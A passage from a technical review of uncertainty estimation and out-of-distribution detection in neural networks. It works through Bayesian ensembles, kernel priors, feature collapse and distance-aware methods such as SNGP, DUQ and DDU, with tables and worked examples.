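| With extension, fitted to familiar images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With extension, also fitted to noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The extension helped a great deal on MNIST and modestly elsewhere. These gains probably come from the hidden layers, so they are weak evidence about the theorem. They also depend on the hidden outputs being unusual for unfamiliar images, which the construction doesn't guarantee. Fitting to noise made the probabilities on familiar images slightly less well calibrated. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that one scale per layer can't give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one.

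### Do uncertainty scores stop changing with distance?

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same piecewise linear structure. They consider a fixed set of ReLU classifiers, such as the members of an ensemble or several passes with dropout, and let a single input feature grow without limit. This is a natural test for medical records, where a patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms would be 1,000 times too large. They prove that softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the mean prediction, and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows.

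Each network's logits are eventually linear in the growing feature, so its softmax output converges. Any average, variance or entropy computed from a fixed set of converging outputs converges too. The formal proof shows that the gradient of each score with respect to the input tends to zero. It assumes that no logit has a zero slope in any feature in the outer region, but about 6.3% of the points in one of the paper's plots violated this assumption. Convergence along a single ray doesn't require it.

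From this, Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs. That doesn't follow from convergence alone, because a detector can still work if the fixed value indicates more uncertainty than the values on familiar inputs. For example, the squared exponential kernel's variance converges to its maximum, and the confidence in the infinite-feature extension converges to 1/K, the lowest possible value.

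Suppose that, far from the training data, four of five networks are certain of one class and the fifth is certain of the other. The mean prediction is 0.8 and the mutual information is 0.72 bits, which would be high for a familiar input. If all five agree, the confidence is 1 and the mutual information is 0. The theorem allows either outcome. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that how the fixed value relates to the networks' diversity still needs to be explored.

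In the earlier example with m = 3α, whether mutual information helps to identify a distant input depends on this diversity. With v = 25α², mutual information rises from about 0.56 bits at α = 1 towards 0.85 as α grows, so it would help even though confidence hardly changes. With v = α², it falls from 0.04 bits towards 0.015, and the distant input looks more familiar by both mutual information and confidence.

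Ulmer and Cinà got results consistent with this when they trained small networks on 500 points forming two interlocking half-moons. A single network had large open-ended regions of constant confidence. With dropout, mutual information was low around the data but also in a band stretching beyond them. An ordinary ensemble reduced this problem, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, almost eliminated it. They accept that detection could in theory succeed with sufficiently diverse networks, but add that it often isn't reliable in practice.

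Ulmer and Cinà's theorem is consistent with the earlier one about Gaussian weights. Theirs allows any number of classes but assumes a finite set of networks and one growing feature. The earlier theorem assumes two classes, a continuous Gaussian distribution over weights, and an input scaled as a whole. Both imply that confidence approaches a constant. Under the Gaussian assumption, that constant is below 1, because some possible weights always favour the other class. Ulmer and Cinà list the Gaussian approach among the possible remedies. Their theorem doesn't cover the infinite-feature extension, because its random functions keep bending however far the input moves.

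In practice, however, averaging over a finite set of networks can give a different result from averaging over the full distribution. With v = α², 99.87% of possible networks agree on the class far from the data. If a user draws 100 networks, the chance that all of them favour the same class is about 87%. If they do, the measured confidence will tend to 1 and the mutual information to 0, as for a single network, even though the theorem's limit for the full distribution is below 1.

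## Why exact Bayesian inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

Sampling more networks approximates the full posterior more closely, but this doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs if the posterior itself is confident about them. D'Angelo and Henning argue that exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, including for common neural networks.

One of the most thorough attempts to sample a posterior suggests that better sampling brings only small gains. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. The run used 512 specialised processors and needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. It produced 720 sampled networks. They then used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction to detect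 images from two other datasets, with these AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The last two methods were designed for detection and need only one network. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Both did far better than the sampled posterior on house numbers. Poor sampling doesn't look like the main obstacle, although about 9% of the predicted probabilities failed a standard convergence check. Mutual information might also have given different scores.

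The result also complicates the common practice of judging new sampling methods by their scores on OOD benchmarks. D'Angelo and Henning object that a higher score indicates a closer approximation to the posterior only if the exact posterior is known to do well on the benchmark.

### Two hypotheses

D'Angelo and Henning offer a thought experiment in which inference is exact and uncertainty still vanishes everywhere. Suppose a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g on a limited range of inputs. Once the data have ruled out h, only g remains, so there is no uncertainty about the function's value at any input, inside or outside that range.

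For example, suppose the unknown function f is either g(x) = x or h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probability, and the label noise has standard deviation 0.5. Before any data arrive, the variance of f(x) is 0.25 at every input. After five labels that lie exactly on g, g is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as h. The variance falls to about 0.00005, both at the training points and at x = 1,000,000.

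The model's confidence at x = 1,000,000 is justified if the true function is one of these two. If the true function differs from both outside the training range, the model is still just as confident, because Bayesian inference only redistributes probability among the functions that the prior allows.

A neural network allows vastly more functions than this, but their number matters less than how the prior distributes probability among them. The network will be noticeably uncertain on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior gives enough probability to many functions that fit the training data but disagree on those inputs.

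### The kernel that a network implies

In the limit of infinite width, this prior over functions is exactly a Gaussian process. A network's output is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are random and independent, and scaled so that the sum stays finite, the central limit theorem implies that the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the number of units grows. D'Angelo and Henning credit Neal with proving this for one hidden layer in 1996, and others later extended it to deeper networks.

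For one hidden layer, the kernel is the same as in Gal and Ghahramani's argument about dropout, apart from two constants:

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(u) h(u′)]

where h is the activation function, and u and u′ are the weighted inputs that a random hidden unit receives for x and x′. The constants σ_w² and σ_b² set the prior variances of the weights and biases.

The squared exponential kernel has two features that link its posterior variance to the density of the data. Its prior variance is the same at every input, and its covariance depends only on the distance between inputs. The kernel for ReLU units has neither. With d input variables, the weighted input u has variance v(x) = σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/d, and the kernel is

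k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(v(x) v(x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where cos θ is the correlation between u and u′. Setting x′ = x gives the prior variance, σ_b² + σ_w² v(x)/2, which grows with the square of the distance from the origin. With one input variable and both constants equal to 1, it is 1.5 at x = 0 and 51.5 at x = 10. The covariance also depends on location. It is 1.53 between x = 0 and x = 1, but 56.5 between x = 10 and x = 11, although the inputs in each pair are the same distance apart.

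To see how this affects the posterior, suppose there are two training points in the plane, at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with a noise variance of 0.02. Each of the three inputs below is the same distance from its nearest training point.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Variance, ReLU kernel | Variance, squared exponential kernel (l = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.83 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
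| (4, 4) | 2.83 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | 1.74 | 1.00 |

The ReLU kernel is still of some use here, since its variance at the training points is only 0.02. This fits Foong and colleagues' finding that exact inference leaves some uncertainty between clusters, which dropout and factorised Gaussians remove. But the variance at the empty centre is only about a fifth of the variance at (4, 0), for reasons unrelated to the density of the data.

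Cosine units come much closer to the squared exponential kernel. Their kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) [exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²|x + x′|²/2d − 2σ_b²)]

The first exponential is a squared exponential kernel with length scale √d/σ_w. The second depends on the distance between x and −x′, the reflection of x′ through the origin. D'Angelo and Henning treat this second term as negligible once the inputs are moderately far from the origin. That is correct unless x is close to −x′. In that case, with both constants equal to 1, the second term adds 0.07 to the covariance, compared with the 0.5 that the first term adds for identical inputs. The prior variance is nearly constant, falling from 1.57 at the origin to 1.50 far away.

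A radial basis unit outputs a bump around a centre, and the centres here are drawn from a Gaussian around the origin. The resulting kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by factors that shrink as either input moves away from the origin. If the bumps and the distribution of centres both have variance 1, the prior variance (excluding the bias) at a distance of 3 is 5% of its value at the origin. An input far from all the centres activates almost no units, so the sampled networks give nearly the same output there.

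Spreading the centres more widely removes this effect, and in the limit gives exactly the squared exponential kernel. But it also makes a random bump less likely to reach any given input. For images with 784 pixels, bumps of standard deviation 1 and centres spread with standard deviation 10 would shrink the kernel by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰⁰, so random centres are practical only with few input variables.

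### Tests on two clusters and on digits

D'Angelo and Henning tested these kernels on 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression so that inference in the infinitely wide networks would be exact. All the architectures fitted the training task well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. With cosine units, the uncertainty looked much like that of the squared exponential kernel. With radial basis units, it looked similar near the data but fell towards the edges of the plot. The ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the density of the data.

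They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample networks of finite width, and moderately wide layers were enough to reproduce the pattern of the infinitely wide network. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, had reported the same agreement for ReLU networks. In a classification version of the task, sampled ReLU networks with five hidden units also agreed with one another in regions without training data.

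The ranking of the kernels on these toy problems didn't carry over to images. In the MNIST tests described earlier, the ReLU kernel detected clothing at least as well as the squared exponential kernel did. Cosine units matched the scores of a squared exponential kernel, as the theory predicts. With σ_w² = 10, their length scale is 8.9 pixel units, and their AUROC was 0.885 on other digits and 0.988 on clothing. A squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 10 scored 0.884 and 0.990. But matching that kernel helps little when pixel distance is a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar.

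D'Angelo and Henning also looked for individual failures of the ReLU kernel. They compared the familiar test digit with the highest uncertainty to the clothing image with the lowest, and found that the digit's uncertainty was much higher. These are the two worst cases, and an AUROC of 0.995 on clothing means that such reversals were rare. More worryingly, the points of lowest uncertainty in the slices of image space they plotted barely looked like digits. The kernel's dependence on |x| may be part of the reason, because it gives dark images a low prior variance whatever they show. This dependence may also have made clothing easier to detect, because clothes usually fill more of the frame than digits do.

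### A periodic function

A kernel can also lose the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs because it includes correct knowledge about the task. D'Angelo and Henning generated 35 noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5, and fitted them with two Gaussian processes. One had a squared exponential kernel and the other a periodic kernel, which for a period of 2π usually takes the form

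k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(|x − x′|/2) / l²)

Like the squared exponential, this kernel has a constant prior variance, but its covariance rises and falls with distance instead of decaying to zero. Inputs a whole number of periods apart have a correlation of 1. For example, x = 100 is 15 periods beyond x = 5.75, so the two have the same posterior mean and variance. The training range covers almost two periods, so every real number is a whole number of periods from some point inside it. The variance is therefore no higher outside the training range than within it.

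| Kernel | Test error | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.029 ± 0.016 | −27.6 ± 0.5 |
| Periodic | 0.014 ± 0.008 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |

The periodic kernel halved the mean squared error on held-out data, although the results varied considerably. The difference in marginal likelihood is clearer, with the data roughly 60 times more probable under the periodic kernel. Users commonly choose kernels by marginal likelihood, which here would select the model that can't detect inputs outside the training range.

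### Does good generalisation conflict with detection?

D'Angelo and Henning see the periodic example as part of a wider trade-off. Prior knowledge improves predictions by ruling functions out, while detection needs many functions that disagree away from the data. They support this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's error on new data. The bound is tighter when the posterior fits the data while staying close to the prior, which favours a prior concentrated on suitable functions.

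The periodic model's prediction at x = 100 is reliable only if the pattern continues, which data between 0 and 12.5 can't establish. If the wave changes at x = 50, the model's predictions beyond that point will be just as confident but wrong. If the pattern does continue, the prediction at x = 100 is as reliable as the one at x = 5.75, and flagging the input would be unhelpful. D'Angelo and Henning introduce OOD detection as finding unseen inputs "for which predictions should not be trusted", and by that standard the model then behaves correctly. It fails only by their formal definition, under which any input outside the support of the training data is OOD.

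Another reply is to choose a prior better suited to detection. When D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two different priors over its weights, both versions fitted the data but their uncertainties differed greatly. Some methods build a weight prior that imitates a chosen Gaussian process, but they need a specified region of inputs in which to match it. D'Angelo and Henning show samples from a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units whose prior was matched in this way, only within a set region. To get the right behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, the user has to say in advance where they will be. This is close to having to train on OOD examples, which sampled uncertainty was supposed to avoid.

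The trade-off also depends on using one model for both prediction and detection. An engineer could predict with the periodic kernel and detect unfamiliar inputs with a squared exponential one. This would work in the example, but the second model would amount to a separate density estimate, and the first model's uncertainty would play no part in detection.

The evidence that good generalisation generally harms detection is weak. In the digit tests, most of the squared exponential and cosine kernels were somewhat more accurate than the ReLU kernel, with no consistent loss in detection. Stronger evidence of a trade-off comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be uncertain on unrelated images. Detection improved on most of the new-class datasets, but accuracy fell by over 10% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on similar photographs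 from other collections.

### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

Bayesian averaging can also harm accuracy when familiar classes appear under changed conditions. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average for CIFAR-10 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network on clean images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

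Their explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of MNIST digits. A fully connected network multiplies the weights attached to these pixels by zero, so the training data contain no information about the weights, and their posterior is exactly their prior. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has random values for these weights. If noise lights up the corners of a test image, the random weights affect the prediction. For example, if the weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 such pixels rise from 0 to 0.5, the input to each hidden unit changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5.

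Conventional training avoids this problem because weight decay pushes weights towards zero if they don't help to fit the data. The trained network's output then doesn't depend on the corners. The same is true of a deep ensemble, since each member is trained this way. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values.

The same reasoning applies to any linear combination of pixels that is constant across the training set. For convolutional networks, it applies to combinations that are constant across small patches. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data vary least. The noise reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but barely affected the conventional network's. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. In another test,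 a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior fell to chance accuracy on MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

One proposed prior gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on many image corruptions, but they still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

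These experiments measured accuracy, but the mechanism that hurts accuracy should help detection. Random weights on the corner pixels should make the sampled networks disagree about an image with bright corners, and that disagreement can be used to flag the image as unfamiliar. The members of a deep ensemble all ignore the corners, so bright corners should not make them disagree. The new prior should reduce the sampled networks' disagreement along with their errors. This supports D'Angelo and Henning's trade-off better than the periodic example does, at least for changes in conditions that leave the correct label the same.

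### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

Li and colleagues extend their criticism of softmax confidence to all methods that use uncertainty about the label to decide whether an input came from a different distribution. They argue that these methods make errors that no refinement can remove, however good the prior or the sampling.

Their simplest example is a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to tell cars from trucks. It confidently classified many pictures of dogs as trucks, and the distribution of its confidence on dogs completely overlapped the distribution on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. This was a single network. A set of sampled networks might still have disagreed about the dogs, but the task doesn't require them to.

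Larger classifiers made similar mistakes. For networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the logits did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate, but at the same kind of threshold it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset.

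Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't fix this. They reason that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation, trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

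The posterior doesn't always collapse, though. For example, the weights on MNIST's corner pixels keep their prior distribution no matter how many digits the network is trained on. Li and colleagues' argument applies when the familiar data fully determine a model's weights, as with a last layer on fixed features. Such a model is a larger version of the two-hypothesis case. For other models, more data need not make detection worse, but the argument still shows that even perfectly measured epistemic uncertainty can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs.

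Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty would be inadequate for detecting unfamiliar inputs even if it followed the density of the data. The training inputs don't show which differences matter to the user. In their example, a training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, and a density model captures how often each breed occurs. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed. The model will then rate dogs as far more unusual than cats, even when the user only wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

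No one appears to have published a direct reply to Li and colleagues, but later evidence is consistent with part of their argument. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained with some wrong labels and found that familiar images they misclassified were often hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. This was mainly due to low-confidence errors, which made up 93.2% of all errors on familiar images in the pooled results.

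These failures don't justify their stronger claim that using supervised models for detection is fundamentally flawed. A score can be useful without directly measuring unfamiliarity, as long as it tends to be higher on unfamiliar inputs, and an AUROC of 0.88 on house numbers is well above chance. But the failures do show that low uncertainty doesn't prove an input is familiar.

Some errors come from the features the network has learned, before any uncertainty is calculated. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even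 with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95 on new classes resembling those in ImageNet. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. But averaging over last-layer weights can't separate a dog from a cat if the network gives them identical features.

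## Networks built to respond to distance from the training data

Several methods train a network's feature map h(x) to keep different inputs apart, so that unfamiliar inputs are less likely to end up with the same features as the training data. The output layer, often a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, gives higher uncertainty as h(x) moves away from the features of the training data. These networks estimate uncertainty in a single forward pass, without dropout samples or an ensemble.

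A two-dimensional test shows why Gaussian processes are attractive for detecting OOD inputs. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) trained several models on two clusters of points, one for each class. The Gaussian process was uncertain far from both clusters, while Monte Carlo dropout and a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. But a Gaussian process can't detect an OOD input if its kernel overestimates the input's similarity to the training data. The abstract's claim that Gaussian processes always give high uncertainty on OOD data is therefore too strong, since the supporting theorem assumes that the similarity computed by the kernel is low.

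### Feature collapse

A kernel applied to learned features can easily overestimate how similar two inputs are. Training rewards features that separate the known classes, and a network can separate them while discarding most of the information in its input. It may then map an unfamiliar input to the features of a familiar one, which is called feature collapse.

Suppose the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) and the training set has one example from each of two classes, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The first coordinate is enough to tell them apart, so the network may learn to ignore the second. The table gives the Gaussian process's variance at the unfamiliar input (1, 10) for three feature maps. The length scale is 1, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01.

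| Feature map | Features of (1, 10) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | (1, 10) | 1.00 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 0.01 |
| (x₁, x₂/10) | (1, 1) | 0.64 |

If the network keeps only x₁, the unfamiliar input has features identical to those of a training example, so the output layer gives it the same low variance. Keeping even a tenth of the second coordinate restores much of the uncertainty.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested two changes to a network, separately and together, on data shaped like two interlocking half-moons. The unmodified network mapped familiar and unfamiliar points close together. Constraining its features kept the points apart, but the ordinary output layer was still confident far from the data because its logits depend on distance from the decision boundary. With a Gaussian process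 output layer but unconstrained features, the network was still confident near the unfamiliar points. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the training data.

### Limiting how far features stretch or shrink distances

The proposed remedy is to require, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to the input from moving the features a long way. The second row of the table violates the lower limit, since (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 10 units apart but have identical features.

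Residual networks offer a way to enforce both limits. Each block of such a network adds a correction r(x) to its input and outputs x + r(x). Suppose that the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. The corrections can then cancel at most a share α of that distance, so the block's outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs. Over m blocks, the limits become (1 − α)^m and (1 + α)^m. For ten blocks, this gives:

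| α | Lower limit L₁ | Upper limit L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

The guarantee is very loose unless α is small. With α = 0.5, two pairs of inputs the same distance apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,049. Liu and colleagues state the result for α up to and including 1, but at α = 1 the lower limit is zero, and a correction of r(x) = −x would map every input to the same point.

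Spectral normalisation controls α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, rescales the matrix to bring the norm down to c. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. If c = 0.9, the method multiplies the matrix by 0.3, so the factors become 0.9 and 0.15. ReLU units don't increase distances, so if a block's correction is a single normalised layer with ReLU units, its α is at most c.

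In practice, users tune c on validation data. Liu and colleagues concede that strictly preserving distance is impossible in most networks and probably undesirable. The features usually have fewer dimensions than the input, so the network has to lose some information. A very small c also pushes every block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn. If the tuned c is above 1, the theorem no longer rules out collapse.

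### SNGP

Liu and colleagues call their method the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). It applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact one would need a matrix with a row for every training example, which for 50,000 images means 2.5 billion entries. SNGP instead computes D random Fourier features,

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b)

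where the entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, the entries of b are uniform between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed. The product φ(x)·φ(x′) approximates a squared exponential kernel on h(x) and h(x′), with a length scale of 1. These are cosine units like those that D'Angelo and Henning studied, but the uniform b removes the extra term that made their kernel only approximately squared exponential.

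The network learns output weights β, and the logit is φ(x)·β. A Laplace approximation then gives the covariance Σ of these weights. For two classes and a prior variance of 1,

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i and the sum runs over all the examples. The variance of the logit at a new input is φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). SNGP uses it to shrink the logit by the same approximate formula that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig used. Far from the training features, the mean logit approaches zero and the variance approaches its maximum, so the prediction approaches an even split.

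Liu and colleagues justify the even split as the safest prediction when nothing is known about the label. They measure error by the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.62 if the less likely class is correct, whereas an even split scores 0.5 whichever class is correct. This justification assumes the worst case, so an even split is needlessly cautious when, for example, a classifier trained on trucks is given a pickup truck.

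Because of the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance depends on the network's predictions as well as on distance. If 100 training examples have the same features, the variance at those features is 1/(1 + 100p(1 − p)). This is 0.04 when the network predicts p = 0.5, but 0.50 when p = 0.99 and 0.91 when p = 0.999. Examples that the network classifies very confidently therefore do little to lower the variance around them.

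Because the number of random features, D, is finite, enough training data can determine all D output weights. The variance then becomes small everywhere, including at unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues describe this situation in their argument about a last layer on fixed features. Increasing D delays the problem but requires more computation.

SNGP takes much less computation than an ensemble. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method, each training step adds a spectral normalisation and an update to a D-by-D matrix, and calculating the variance adds only a little computation to each prediction. The 2022 version updates the matrix only in the last pass through the training data. Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP consistently outperformed other single-network methods at detecting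 OOD inputs on image and language benchmarks. They also found that ensembles of SNGP networks improved results further, and recommended using them whenever possible.

### DUQ and DDU

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns one centroid in feature space for each class. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. In a two-dimensional example from the original work, a deep ensemble had low uncertainty far from the data.

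DUQ discourages feature collapse with a gradient penalty instead of spectral normalisation. As Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe it, the penalty is

λ (|∇h(x)| − 1)²

where |∇h(x)| is the overall size of the features' gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength. This works with any architecture, but it roughly doubles the computation for backpropagation. It also doesn't rule out collapse. In the earlier example, the feature map that keeps only x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), whose size is exactly 1, so the penalty is zero even though the network ignores x₂ completely.

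Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), introduced by Mukhoti and colleagues in 2021, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier and uses spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. The uncertainty of an input with features z is then its negative log density, which for a class with mean μ and covariance C is

½ (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) + ½ log det C + constant

The quadratic expression in the first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving one unit from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. The standard Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all the classes and takes the distance to the nearest class mean.

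Fitting the Gaussians needs only one extra pass over the training data, but the covariance matrices can be large. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, they have about 4 billion entries in total. If a class has 500 training images, those are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix over 2,048 features, so the user has to simplify or regularise it. Liu and colleagues called the early results of DDU and similar methods encouraging on small benchmarks such as CIFAR, but considered the methods too demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

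### Which distance should the features preserve?

Liu and colleagues' theory requires a distance that reflects meaning. For sentences, they suggest measuring similarity of meaning instead of counting the words that differ. Spectral normalisation, however, preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is pixel distance. The earlier digit example showed that pixel distance can be a poor guide to what an image depicts.

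Under a tight constraint, distances between features have the same faults as distances between pixels, and a loose constraint guarantees little. An intermediate constraint could still work if training enlarges the differences that matter and the constraint keeps the others from disappearing. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so evidence that these methods work on images has to come from experiments.

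The formal definition of distance awareness also has a problem. Liu and colleagues require uncertainty to depend monotonically on the average distance from an input to the training data, and give the Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel as an example. But suppose the training data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The average distance to them is 1 from the empty centre and about 1.27 from a point on the circle. A model that met the definition by becoming less certain as this distance grew would be more confident at the centre than at the training data. With a short enough length scale, the Gaussian process is correctly more confident at the training data. Distance to the nearest training examples would fit the intended behaviour better.

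### Does the constraint improve the scores?

Postels and colleagues tested whether a stronger distance-preserving constraint gives better uncertainty estimates, as it should, at least up to a point, if preserving distance is what makes these methods work. They varied the constraint's strength in small networks trained on MNIST digits, then measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct predictions from incorrect ones on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between this measure and the strength of the constraint was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. It was 0.76 for MIR, which doesn't preserve distances but trains the network so that its input can be reconstructed from its features. For the distance-based methods, they also report no strong correlation between the constraint's strength and OOD detection performance.

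This is evidence against a simple link between the constraint and the quality of the scores. However, Postels and colleagues describe the networks as multilayer perceptrons with three hidden layers. If these had no residual connections, spectral normalisation would have imposed only the upper limit on distances, and we could learn little about preventing collapse from the SNGP and DDU results.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tests how CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre, affects detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and computed a Mahalanobis score from the combined features of an early and a late stage. A small network then combined this score with the entropy of the prediction and the similarity to the closest class mean. The table gives the AUROC of the combined score.

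| OOD images | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

Removing CenterLoss improved detection on all three sets, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. But each column comes from a single training run. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, a gap of 0.0117 between two single runs is about what chance alone would produce.

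The study also gives only limited support to the Mahalanobis score. Ray trained the additional network to recognise house numbers and noise as unfamiliar, so two of the three test sets contained kinds of images it had seen in training, although not the same images. On an ordinary network, a plain Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.867 for softmax confidence. That network was only 87.1% accurate, which makes it a weak basis for comparison. The Mahalanobis method did far better in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, so its performance evidently depends heavily on the features and its setup.

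Ray uses "feature collapse" to mean that one direction accounts for most of the features' variance, which differs from an unfamiliar image having the same features as a familiar one. Ray suggests that CenterLoss hurts because it squeezes the space between classes. But the reported measure of compactness rose from 2.5 to 7.5, and tightening the clusters without moving their centres would increase the Mahalanobis distance of any point between them. CenterLoss may instead pull unfamiliar images into the clusters along with familiar ones, but the experiments didn't measure this.

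### Recognising wrong predictions under changed conditions

Postels and colleagues' main criticism is that most of these methods poorly predict when a network will make mistakes under changed conditions. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on images corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated midday driving scenes, then tested them on scenes with a lower sun or heavier rain. The AUROC here is the probability that a random incorrect prediction has higher uncertainty than a random correct one.

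| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
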